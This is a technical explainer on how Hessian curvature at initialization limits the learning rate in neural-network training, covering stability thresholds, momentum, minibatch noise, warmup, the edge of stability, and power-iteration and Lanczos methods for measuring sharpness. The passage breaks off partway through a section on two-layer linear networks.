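# Curvature at initialization and the largest usable learning rate

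## How curvature limits the learning rate

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is the search for weights that make the network's outputs correct on a set of examples. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the outputs are. The squared loss averages the squared differences between outputs and targets, while the cross-entropy loss, usual in classification, is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the training program computes the gradient ∇L, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

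w ← w − η∇L(w)

If the learning rate η is too small, training takes many more steps than it needs, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss grows until the run fails. The largest usable learning rate depends on how strongly the loss surface curves around the current weights. Curvature at the starting weights is of special interest because an engineer can measure it before training.

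### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian, H, gives its curvature. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so computing it in full is impractical. Power iteration, described in the next section, finds the Hessian's dominant eigenvalue without forming the matrix.

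A small change to the weights along an eigenvector of H changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the eigenvalue λ is the change in the gradient per unit moved. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss surface forms a narrow, steep valley in that direction, a small positive one means a shallow valley, and a negative one means the surface bends downward on both sides, as across the top of a ridge.

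The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so it equals the sharpness unless a negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude. In trained networks the difference rarely matters. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, measured the largest and smallest eigenvalues while pretraining language models of 43 million to 787 million weights. The smallest eigenvalue was negative throughout, but after warmup its magnitude stayed below a tenth of the sharpness. This result doesn't cover the first steps of training, so at initialization it is safer to check the sign of the dominant eigenvalue than to assume it is positive.

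In the usual scheme, which Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) set out in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, each starting weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/n, where n is the number of units feeding into the layer. Each unit adds up n such terms, and dividing the variance by n keeps the sum from growing with the width of the network. The choice of σ and of the scaling with n, called the initialization, determines where on the loss surface training begins, and therefore the initial sharpness, λ₀.

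### The limit on a quadratic loss

The relation between sharpness and learning rate is exact when the loss is quadratic. Take L(w) = ½wᵀHw, with a fixed H whose eigenvalues are all positive. The minimum lies at w = 0, so w is itself the error. The gradient is Hw, and one step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηHw = (I − ηH)w

Now write w as a sum of components along the eigenvectors of H. The step multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ and leaves it otherwise alone, so after t steps the factor is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. If ηλ is below 1, the component shrinks and keeps its sign. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side, but closer in. Above 2 it lands farther away each time, and the oscillation grows exponentially. Stability along every direction therefore requires ηλ < 2 for every eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue is the one that binds:

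η < 2/λ₁

Suppose a quadratic loss in two weights has the Hessian H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its eigenvalues are 3, along the direction (1, 1), and 1, along (1, −1), so the limit on the learning rate is 2/3. Training starts at w = (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1) and has a loss of 4. At η = 0.5, the multipliers are −0.5 and 0.5. The first step moves the weights to (0, −1) and reduces the loss to 1, and each later step also divides the loss by four. At η = 0.7, the multipliers are −1.1 and 0.3, and training diverges. The loss first dips to 3.72, because it falls more along (1, −1) than it rises along (1, 1), but it climbs to 4.40 on the second step and about 20 on the tenth.

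A larger learning rate speeds progress along flat directions, but the sharpest direction limits how large the rate can be. If the eigenvalues were 1,000 and 1, the rate would have to stay below 0.002, and the component along the flat direction would then shrink by less than 0.2% per step.

A smooth loss is approximately quadratic near any given point, with the Hessian at that point as H, so 2/λ₁ is also the local stability threshold of a neural network. This threshold applies only to directions with positive eigenvalues. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the multiplier is 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1 at every learning rate, so the quadratic model always predicts divergence. Cai and colleagues found this divergence in their local models of language-model training, while the real runs remained stable.

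### Momentum and minibatches

Few people train networks with plain gradient descent. Momentum adds to each update a fraction β of the previous one, so that steps in a consistent direction build up. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the error x then follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁

With momentum, as with plain gradient descent, the learning rate is at its limit when each step flips the sign of x without changing its size. Substituting xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ = xₜ₋₁ into the update gives ηλ = 2 + 2β, so the limit is 2(1+β)/λ₁. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof, as well as the limit for Nesterov momentum, 2(1+β)/((1+2β)λ₁). Nesterov momentum evaluates the gradient a little ahead of the current weights. At the common setting β = 0.9, ordinary momentum nearly doubles the limit, from 2/λ₁ to 3.8/λ₁, while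 Nesterov momentum lowers it to about 1.36/λ₁. In the two-weight example, training diverged at a rate of 0.7 but would converge at that rate with ordinary momentum.

The other departure from the textbook case is noise. Training programs estimate the gradient from a small random sample of examples, a minibatch, and the method is then stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The curvature along the sharpest direction now differs from batch to batch. Call it h, with average λ₁. Each step multiplies the squared error by (1 − ηh)², and the average of this factor is

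(1 − ηλ₁)² + η² Var(h)

The variance term is never negative, so fluctuations in curvature can only lower the learning-rate limit. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) notes that the factor is convex in h, so high-curvature batches raise it more than low-curvature batches lower it. Suppose λ₁ = 3 as before, but half the batches have curvature 1 and half have 5. The variance is then 4, and the limit drops from 0.67 to 0.46. At η = 0.5 the multipliers are 0.5 and −1.5, and their squares average 1.25, so the mean squared error grows.

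"Unstable" has a weaker meaning here than in the noiseless case, though. Together, one batch of each kind multiplies the size of the error by 0.75, so a typical run in this example still converges, but rare runs with long strings of sharp batches raise the average. *Stochastic learning flow* also distinguishes the threshold for the variance, which is below the noiseless threshold, from the threshold for typical trajectories, which is above the noiseless threshold.

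Larger batches average out the fluctuation. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, proved that the largest stable learning rate never decreases as the batch grows, and that at moderate batch sizes it is already close to the full-batch value. For one quadratic model, *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) gives a ceiling of 2B/((B+1)λ₁) at batch size B, which is half the full-batch limit for single examples and 97% of it for batches of 32. A further condition sums contributions from all the eigenvalues, so many moderately curved directions together can lower the limit even when none is near its own threshold. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) shows that this effect can make the largest stable rate proportional to the batch size, as long as the batch is small compared with the effective rank of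 the inputs (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably). For larger batches, the rate levels off at the full-batch limit.

Momentum and noise interact badly. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, derived the limit for a single direction with average curvature a and batch-to-batch variance σ²:

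1/η_max = a / (2(1+β)) + σ² / (2a(1−β))

When curvature does not vary between batches, the limit is the classical one for momentum. When it varies a lot, momentum lowers the limit because the noise accumulates over many steps. For mean curvature a = 3, variance σ² = 4 and momentum β = 0.9, the largest stable learning rate is 0.13, compared with 0.46 without momentum. Experiments on small image classifiers agree with both extremes. The curvature at which training settled corresponded to a limit on the learning rate times the curvature of 2(1+β) for large batches and 2(1−β) for small ones. Much ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, falls between the two. Finding the limit therefore requires some estimate of the batch noise as well as the largest curvature λ₁ and β.

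### Warmup

Warmup means starting training at a low learning rate and raising it to its peak over the first steps. Kalra and Barkeshli trace its modern use to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), which introduced residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layer. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the usual rate of 0.1 was "slightly too large to start converging", so He and colleagues trained at 0.01 until the training error fell below 80%, which took about 400 steps, and then switched to 0.1. When the network started at 0.1 instead, it took several passes through the data to begin learning but reached similar accuracy. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), the same group kept the 400 warmup steps for its CIFAR experiments but remarked that a redesigned residual unit did not need them.

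The gradual form came from an attempt to train on very large batches. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, wanted to train a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, in one hour. They raised the batch from 256 images to 8,192 and followed a linear scaling rule: multiply the batch by k, multiply the learning rate by k. Their argument was that k small steps and one step k times as long end in about the same place, provided the gradient changes little in between. Early in training it changes a lot. Five epochs (passes through the data) at the low rate did not solve the problem, because the training error could spike at the jump to the high one. So they raised the rate by a constant amount at every step, reaching the peak after five epochs, and matched the accuracy of small-batch training. Kalra and Barkeshli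 (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, write this linear warmup as

ηₜ = η_init + (η_peak − η_init) · t/T

where T is the number of warmup steps and η_init is usually zero.

The success of warmup is hard to explain with the quadratic model. If H never changed, training would diverge at any peak rate above 2/λ₁, and warmup would only delay the divergence. Warmup can therefore raise the largest usable peak rate only if the curvature changes as the rate increases.

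### Why the curvature moves

It does change, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For an example with output z = f(w) and loss ℓ(z), differentiating twice splits the Hessian in two:

H = ℓ″(z) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(z) ∇²f

This holds for a single output, and the full Hessian is the average over the examples. The first term, the Gauss–Newton part, depends on how sensitive the output is to the weights, and for the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues. The second term, the residual part, multiplies the remaining error ℓ′ by the curvature of the network function. For the squared loss, it is zero when the network fits every example exactly. Cohen and colleagues report that the Gauss–Newton part tends to dominate in practice.

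A network with a single weight shows how this affects the limit. Let the output be w², the target 1 and the loss ½(w² − 1)². The Gauss–Newton part of the curvature is 4w² and the residual part is 2(w² − 1). Training that starts at w = 0.5 begins with a curvature of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which sets no upper limit on the rate, and moves towards w = 1, where the curvature is 4 and the limit is 0.5. Training that starts at w = 2 begins with a curvature of 16 + 6 = 22, which gives a limit of 0.09, and ends at the same minimum. Although the two runs differ only in initialization, the starting curvature gives too loose a limit from w = 0.5 and too tight a limit from w = 2.

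### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In real networks, sharpness usually rises during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected tanh network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full batch at every step to exclude noise. With the squared loss and a very low learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose throughout training, staying below the threshold of 600. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

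They then repeated the run at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 2/0.01 = 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts. About 215 steps later, the oscillations were large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then started falling again, whereas the quadratic model predicts divergence. It fluctuated from step to step but clearly declined over longer stretches, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again until it reached the new threshold, which shows that the higher learning rate had been holding it down.

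The same pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks, a small Transformer and three standard image classifiers. However, sharpness rises little in shallow or very wide networks or on easy data. With the cross-entropy loss, it often falls at the end of training because ℓ″ shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. Networks trained with the squared loss and batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations using batch statistics, sometimes started with high sharpness that collapsed as soon as training began.

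Cohen and colleagues could not extend the precise rule to minibatches, where the sharpness often settles below 2/η or does not settle. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the quantity that reaches 2/η in SGD is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. They proved that SGD can be unstable when this batch sharpness is above 2/η, even if λ₁ is below 2/η.

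Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived how far below 2/η the ordinary sharpness then sits. Their starting point is an earlier account of the full-batch case, by Damian, Nichani and Lee. Progressive sharpening pushes the sharpness up at a rate s. Wide swings along the sharpest direction push it down, through the third derivative of the loss, with a strength r. The two balance only when the average squared swing has one particular size, 2s/r. Gradient noise of variance σ² along that direction keeps adding to the swings, so each step has to shrink them by a compensating amount, and steps shrink swings only when the sharpness is below 2/η. The resulting gap is

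2/η − λ₁ ≈ ηrσ² / (4s)

Since σ² is inversely proportional to batch size, the gap should be too. On the same kind of tanh network at η = 0.01, the sharpness levelled off at 207.8 with the full batch and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the figures were 202 and 131. The measured gap scaled as batch size to the power −1.27, so it shrank somewhat faster than the predicted power of −1. The derivation also assumes that s, r and the Hessian stay constant during the plateau, and the absolute size of the gap is sensitive to how one measures s. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence for the mechanism than for computing a limit in advance.

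The edge of stability also appears in language models. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs. At each checkpoint, they simulated training on the local quadratic model, corrected for negative curvature, at learning rates near the one actually used. At many checkpoints, the simulation diverged at rates just above the one in use. The effect disappeared with small batches and after large cuts in the learning rate.

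Cohen and colleagues followed a standard image classifier, a VGG network with batch normalization, along the path that infinitely small steps would take. Its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A rate that stayed below 2/λ₁ along the whole path would have to be under 0.0009 and would need at least 16,622 steps. The network trained in 329 steps at a rate of 0.16, which is about 180 times that limit but half of 2/λ₀. In a separate test, a constant rate of 1/λ₀ performed much better than a rule that reset the rate to 1/λ₁ as the sharpness changed. On this evidence, the initial curvature is a far better guide to a workable rate than the curvature met later. It is unclear whether it also sets the largest usable rate. Rates above 2/λ₀ sometimes work, because a run can survive a brief rise in the loss, called a catapult, and end in a flatter region. Warmup also gives the sharpness time to change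 before the rate peaks.

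## Measuring curvature by power iteration: a digit recognizer, 1992

To choose a learning rate from λ₀, an engineer has to measure λ₀ without writing out the Hessian. In 1992 LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter described a way to do this with less computation than one pass through the training data, in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*. They trained with SGD on one example at a time. Most existing methods for adjusting the rate relied on detecting oscillations in the gradient, which made them hard to use with SGD because its gradient fluctuates from example to example anyway.

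### The recipe

The procedure uses only ordinary gradients:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per weight, and pick two small constants α and γ, for instance 0.01 each.
2. Pick a training example and compute its gradient g₁ at the current weights w.
3. Move the weights to w + αd, where d = v/‖v‖ is v rescaled to length 1.
4. Compute the gradient g₂ of the same example there, then restore the weights.
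5. Replace v with (1 − γ)v + γ(g₂ − g₁)/α.
6. Repeat from step 2 with another example until the length of v settles. Then set η = 1/‖v‖ and start training.

Steps 2 to 4 multiply the Hessian H by d. When the weights move by αd, the gradient changes by about αHd, so (g₂ − g₁)/α approximates Hd with an error proportional to α. This takes two forward and two backward passes through the network.

Using each product as the next vector is power iteration. To see why it finds the top eigenvalue, write the starting vector as a sum of components along the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of H. After k multiplications,

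Hᵏv = c₁λ₁ᵏu₁ + c₂λ₂ᵏu₂ + …

If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, the component along u₁ outgrows the others, and d turns towards u₁. Once d points along u₁, the length of Hd is λ₁. The more common estimate of λ₁ is the Rayleigh quotient, dᵀHd, the curvature of the loss along d.

Take the two-weight Hessian from before, H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and start from (1, 0):

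| Product | Direction of v | Rayleigh quotient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | 2.976 | 0.024 |
| 4 | (14, 13) | 2.997 | 0.0027 |

The error in the Rayleigh quotient falls by a factor of 5, then 8.2, then 8.9. Each multiplication shrinks the unwanted component threefold relative to the top one, and the error depends on the square of that component, so the factor approaches (λ₁/λ₂)² = 9. The length of Hd converges at the same rate (2.24, 2.86, 2.98) but does not give the sign of the eigenvalue.

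On a whole training set, each product takes two passes through the data. LeCun and colleagues estimated that a good estimate needs about ten products, or 20 passes, though their own test runs lasted five passes. The running average in step 5 avoids most of this computation, because each step uses a single example and v averages over roughly the last 1/γ examples. A large γ gives a fast but noisy estimate that also tends to be slightly low, so they started at 0.1 and lowered it until the length of v fluctuated by less than about 10%.

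The averaging also restricts the procedure to positive eigenvalues, which are the ones that limit the learning rate. When v lies along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue λ, its length settles at λ. When the eigenvalue is negative, each new term in the average points against v and shrinks it towards zero.

### Why 1/λ₁ and not 2/λ₁

The recipe sets the learning rate at 1/λ₁, half the stability limit of 2/λ₁. For a single weight with curvature h, a step at η = 1/h lands exactly on the minimum. With many weights, the best rate lies between 1/λ₁ and 2/λ₁, and LeCun and colleagues chose the lower end because it was safe and close enough to the best.

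On a quadratic loss, the best constant rate is 2/(λ₁ + λ_min), at which the sharpest and flattest directions shrink equally fast. For the two-weight Hessian this is 0.5, compared with 0.33 for 1/λ₁. When the flattest curvature is tiny, the formula gives almost exactly 2/λ₁, and a slight underestimate of λ₁ can make training diverge. Halving the rate to 1/λ₁ slows progress along the flat directions by at most about a factor of two, and it leaves a margin for error, which is useful because Rayleigh quotients approach λ₁ from below. For example, the second estimate in the table gives η = 2/2.8 = 0.71, which is above the true limit of 0.67, whereas η = 1/2.8 = 0.36 is safe. Noise from single examples lowers the limit further.

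### Tests on handwritten digits

LeCun and colleagues tested the recipe on images of handwritten digits from NIST, the US standards agency. Network 1 had four hidden layers with local connections, and many connections shared a weight, so its 64,638 connections used only 1,278 free weights. Network 2 was fully connected, with 30 hidden units and 23,860 weights.

Network 1 was small enough that they could compute its full Hessian on 300 examples and find the eigenvalues with a standard numerical routine. The largest eigenvalue, the estimate from power iteration on the whole set and the running average all agreed to within 1%. On a set of 1,000 examples, the running average came within 10% of its final value in fewer than 200 examples, or about 400 gradient computations. The estimate changed little from one part of the set to another, so a larger set would not need more iterations. They concluded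 that the architecture, the starting weights and simple statistics of the inputs largely determine the top eigenvalue.

The starting weights mattered a good deal. Different random draws gave these ranges:

| Network | λ₁ | Recommended rate, 1/λ₁ | Limit, 2/λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–250 | 0.0125–0.004 | 0.025–0.008 |
| 2 | 250–400 | 0.004–0.0025 | 0.008–0.005 |

For network 1, the recommended rate for the flattest start, 0.0125, is above the limit for the sharpest start, 0.008. A rate tuned on one set of starting weights could therefore be unstable on another set drawn by the same rule.

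To test the predicted rate, they trained network 1 on 1,000 examples and network 2 on 300 at a range of learning rates. They plotted the mean squared error after each of the first five passes against the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted one. In both networks the best rate was very close to the prediction. Each plot shows a single draw of starting weights, but other draws and other training sets gave similar results.

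The test lasted only five passes over a few hundred examples, which left little time for progressive sharpening. LeCun and colleagues reported that the best rate seemed to change only slightly early in training, and they expected long runs to need a lower rate once the weights began to wander around a minimum. The experiment supports λ₀ as a guide to the best rate for early training. It did not include warmup and was not designed to find the largest usable rate.

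They also proposed two extensions. The first estimates the curvature when each weight has its own learning rate, by rescaling the perturbation and the gradient difference by the square roots of the per-weight factors. The second tracks several top eigenvectors and takes smaller steps along them, so that the remaining directions can have a higher rate. With five eigenvectors, they expected a gain of 3 to 10 times in a typical network, which is the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the fifth.

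### Exact Hessian-vector products

The finite difference in the recipe is inaccurate if α is large, because the curvature changes between the two points, and also if α is small, because the computer loses digits when it adds a tiny number to a large one and again when it subtracts two nearly equal gradients. In *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, Pearlmutter (1993) set out to remove this weakness.

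The one-weight network from the previous section shows both problems. Its gradient is 2w(w² − 1), and its curvature at w = 2 is 22. With α = 0.01, the finite difference gives 22.12. With α = 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, 2 + α rounds to 2, so the two gradients are identical and the estimated curvature is zero.

Pearlmutter replaced the difference by the derivative that it approximates:

Hv = d/dr ∇L(w + rv), evaluated at r = 0

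A program computes the gradient through a sequence of simple operations, and the rules of calculus give a matching operation for each one that computes its derivative with respect to r. A dot denotes this derivative. In the one-weight network with v = 1, the output is z = w² = 4, so ż = 2wv = 4. The error is e = z − 1 = 3, so ė = 4. The gradient is g = 2we = 12, so ġ = 2ve + 2wė = 6 + 16 = 22. This result is exact. The 6 is the residual part of the curvature, and the 16 is the Gauss–Newton part.

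Pearlmutter estimated that the exact Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as one gradient. Møller independently derived the same algorithm in *Exact Calculation of the Product of the Hessian Matrix* (1993), and counted about 2.5 times the work of a gradient alone to compute both the gradient and the product. He also found that using exact products instead of approximate ones in an optimizer gave only a minor speedup. The finite difference is often accurate enough, although its relative error can reach 2ε/α when the gradient has relative error ε.

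Machine-learning libraries can compute the same product by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with v, and differentiating the result, since Hv = ∇(vᵀ∇L). Pearlmutter credits this form to Paul Werbos (1988). *Position* (Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which current libraries take two to four times as long to compute this product as a gradient, and use two to three times the memory.

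The finite difference has returned for very large models, whose weights are spread over many processors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, note that the standard exact routines usually force the processors to collect the full set of weights. They instead let each processor shift its own share of the weights and take the difference between gradients on both sides of the current point:

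Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

The first-order errors cancel, leaving an error proportional to ε². In the one-weight network, ε = 0.01 now gives 22.0002. They derived a best step that grows with the cube root of the rounding error, about 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻¹ in the coarser 16-bit format common in training. In their experiments, somewhat smaller steps worked better. For a language model with 160 million weights, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² the measured eigenvalues resembled those of a random matrix.

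### When power iteration misleads

Power iteration is slow to find the top eigenvector when the top two eigenvalues are close. With eigenvalues of 3 and 2.9, it takes 68 steps to shrink the component along the second eigenvector tenfold relative to the first. But a learning-rate limit requires only the eigenvalue, and a poor eigenvector can still give a good estimate of it. An equal mixture of the two eigenvectors has a Rayleigh quotient of 2.95, within 2% of the correct value. *Estimating the largest eigenvalue of a positive definite matrix* (O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft, 1979) showed that the Rayleigh quotient is often good after very few steps, even for large matrices with a small gap. For a random start, Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved in 1992 that the error of the eigenvalue can be bounded without using the ratio of the top two eigenvalues. *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power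 Method with a Random Start* (Del Corso, 1995) proved that any bound on the error of the eigenvector must depend on that ratio.

A large negative eigenvalue causes a worse error, because power iteration converges to the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and −4, it converges to −4. An engineer who looked only at the length of Hd would take the sharpness to be 4 and the limit to be 0.5 instead of 0.67. The Rayleigh quotient gives the correct sign. A shift fixes the error. Iterating with H + 4I adds 4 to every eigenvalue, giving 7, 5 and 0, and subtracting 4 from the result recovers the sharpness, 3. Convergence is slower, since the error now shrinks by a factor of (7/5)², or about 2, per step. LeCun and colleagues used a shift to find the smallest eigenvalue, iterating with H − λ₁I once they had λ₁.

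This problem arises in practice. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Meterez, Nair and colleagues examined a Transformer with about 150 million weights, trained with Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. They rescaled the Hessian by those step sizes and found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Cai and colleagues had found only small negative eigenvalues after warmup.

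The random start can also delay convergence. In n dimensions, the squared component of a random unit vector along any one direction averages 1/n, so with a million weights the first Rayleigh quotient is close to the average eigenvalue, which can be far below the largest. In the worst case, where all the other eigenvalues equal λ₂, the top component catches up with the rest after about 6 steps if λ₁/λ₂ is 3, but only after about 72 if it is 1.1. A program that tracks the sharpness during training can avoid most of this delay by restarting from the last eigenvector it found. In exact arithmetic, a start with no component along u₁ never finds λ₁. In the two-weight example, the estimate from (1, −1) is 1 at every step.

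Measuring on too little data distorts the result in the other direction, making the curvature look too high. In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) used a single batch of 512 images to compute the 100 sharpest directions of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Along those directions, the curvature on that same batch was about ten times the curvature on the full training set, while other batches gave values close to the full-set figure. The directions are the sharpest partly because of which images happened to be in the batch. The bias was smaller with 2,048 images.

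A learning rate based on such a measurement would be about ten times too low. A second batch helps to bracket the true value of λ₁. On average, the first batch's top eigenvalue is too high, while the second batch's curvature in the direction of that eigenvalue is too low, because no direction has a larger full-set curvature than λ₁. The strength of the bias at initialization is less clear, since Tatzel and colleagues took these measurements on a trained network. LeCun and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples near the start of training, but their networks were tiny. For language models, Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between curvature measured on 10 million and on 100 million tokens (word fragments).

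Dropout is another source of noise. It switches off random units during training, so the Hessian changes from one product to the next. Tatzel and colleagues removed dropout before measuring.

### Lanczos iteration

Power iteration keeps only the last vector it computes, while Lanczos iteration uses all of them. After q multiplications by H, Lanczos iteration has the vectors v, Hv, H²v, …, H^q v, and it finds the largest Rayleigh quotient among all their linear combinations. Since the last vector is one of those combinations, the estimate is never worse than that of power iteration after the same number of multiplications.

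In practice the program builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …. At each step it multiplies the newest one by H, subtracts the parts that lie along the last two, and rescales what remains:

βₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁, with αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ

The α values go on the diagonal of a small matrix and the β values go next to it, with zeros everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the estimate. For the two-weight Hessian with q₁ = (1, 0), the first product is (2, 1), so α₁ = 2. Subtracting 2q₁ leaves (0, 1), so β₂ = 1 and q₂ = (0, 1). The second product gives α₂ = 2. The small matrix is then [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and its largest eigenvalue is exactly 3, whereas power iteration gave 2.8 after two products.

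On large matrices, the advantage of Lanczos iteration over power iteration grows with the accuracy required. In *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues*, Tropp (2021) proved that, for a family of methods that includes Lanczos iteration, the number of steps needed for a relative error ε grows like 1/√ε, with no assumption about the gap. For power iteration it grows like 1/ε. Cutting the error a hundredfold therefore takes about ten times as many Lanczos steps, or a hundred times as many steps of power iteration.

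Tropp showed that if the j-th eigenvalue falls off like 1/j, the initial period of little progress lasts a fixed number of steps, however many weights there are. Meterez and colleagues measured nearly this rate of decay, with an exponent of about 0.96, in the tail of the spectrum of their language model's Gauss–Newton matrix. Lanczos iteration also needs no shift, because adding a constant to every eigenvalue of H adds the same constant to the estimate and changes nothing else. Large negative eigenvalues still slow it down, since it has to resolve both ends of the spectrum.

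The main difficulty is rounding error, which gradually makes the vectors stop being perpendicular. The small matrix then acquires "ghost" eigenvalues, false duplicates of real ones. The standard fix is to store all the earlier vectors and subtract from each new vector its components along them. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps. They ran 1,200 steps because they wanted the small eigenvalues too, and storing the vectors took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors.

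Measuring the sharpness alone takes far fewer steps. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, used 40 Lanczos steps for image classifiers and 45 for Transformers trained on translation and language modeling. They stored the vectors in 64-bit precision and reorthogonalized them at every step. The estimate converged in every case except a residual network that applied its activation function before batch normalization. Its top eigenvalue was barely separated from the rest, so they used 200 steps for it.

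An estimate can settle for a while at a lower eigenvalue before moving on to the top one. *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm* (Parlett, Simon and Stringer, 1982) discusses this "misconvergence". Running extra steps, or repeating the measurement from another random vector, guards against it. At two to four gradients per product, 40 steps take as much computation as 80 to 160 gradients on the same data, which is little compared with a training run of many thousands of steps.

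### Software in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now need to write these routines themselves. Dangel and colleagues built curvlinops, a PyTorch library that represents the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix and several approximations as objects that a program can multiply by a vector as if they were ordinary matrices. The library sums the products over batches with the right scaling, and SciPy's eigenvalue solvers can use the objects directly.

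*PyHessian* (2019) computes the top eigenvalues, the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues) and the spectral density, which describes how the eigenvalues are distributed. For the density it uses stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which runs Lanczos iteration from random vectors and converts the resulting small matrices into an estimate of the whole distribution. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explained this method for a machine-learning audience, and its TensorFlow and JAX code is also public. Meterez and colleagues list both of these older tools among the current open-source options and have released their own code.

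Granziol and Juarev wrote finite-difference code for models too large for one processor. On a language model with 32 billion weights, it ran about four times as fast as an earlier package, HessFormer. In two timing tests, Lanczos iteration added less than 2% to the time taken by the Hessian-vector products. The largest model they measured was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, which had very large negative eigenvalues. They had enough compute for only ten Lanczos steps on it and did not make the vectors perpendicular again. Lanczos estimates approach the extreme eigenvalues from inside the spectrum, so a run this short is more likely to understate the sharpness than to overstate it. If it does understate the sharpness, a learning-rate limit based on the estimate would be too high.

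## Training above the limit: a two-layer linear network

Wide networks can train at learning rates several times higher than 2/λ₀, the limit that the quadratic model sets for plain gradient descent. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) explains how, using a two-layer linear network whose training reduces to two equations. These equations predict a second limit, 4/λ₀, above which training fails. The paper then tests how well both limits hold in deep networks.

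### The network and its curvature

The network has one hidden layer of n units and no activation function. In the simplest version it trains on a single example, with input 1 and target 0. Its output is

f = u·v / √n

where u holds the n weights into the hidden layer and v the n weights out of it. Each weight starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the factor 1/√n replaces the usual scaling of the variance with width. The loss is ½f². The output is linear in the input, but it multiplies weights together, so the loss is not quadratic in the weights and its curvature can change.

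Lewkowycz and colleagues measured curvature with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead of the Hessian. For m training examples, the NTK is an m × m matrix with one entry for each pair of examples:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/m) ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The gradients are of the output with respect to the weights. An entry is large when a weight change that raises the output on one example also raises it on the other.

For the squared loss ℓ″ = 1, so the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the examples. If J is the matrix with one gradient per row, this average is JᵀJ/m. The NTK is JJᵀ/m, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. The top eigenvalue of the NTK, written λ in this section, therefore differs from the sharpness only through the residual part of the Hessian. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes λ and the sharpness as nearly equivalent, up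 to a constant, under the squared loss.

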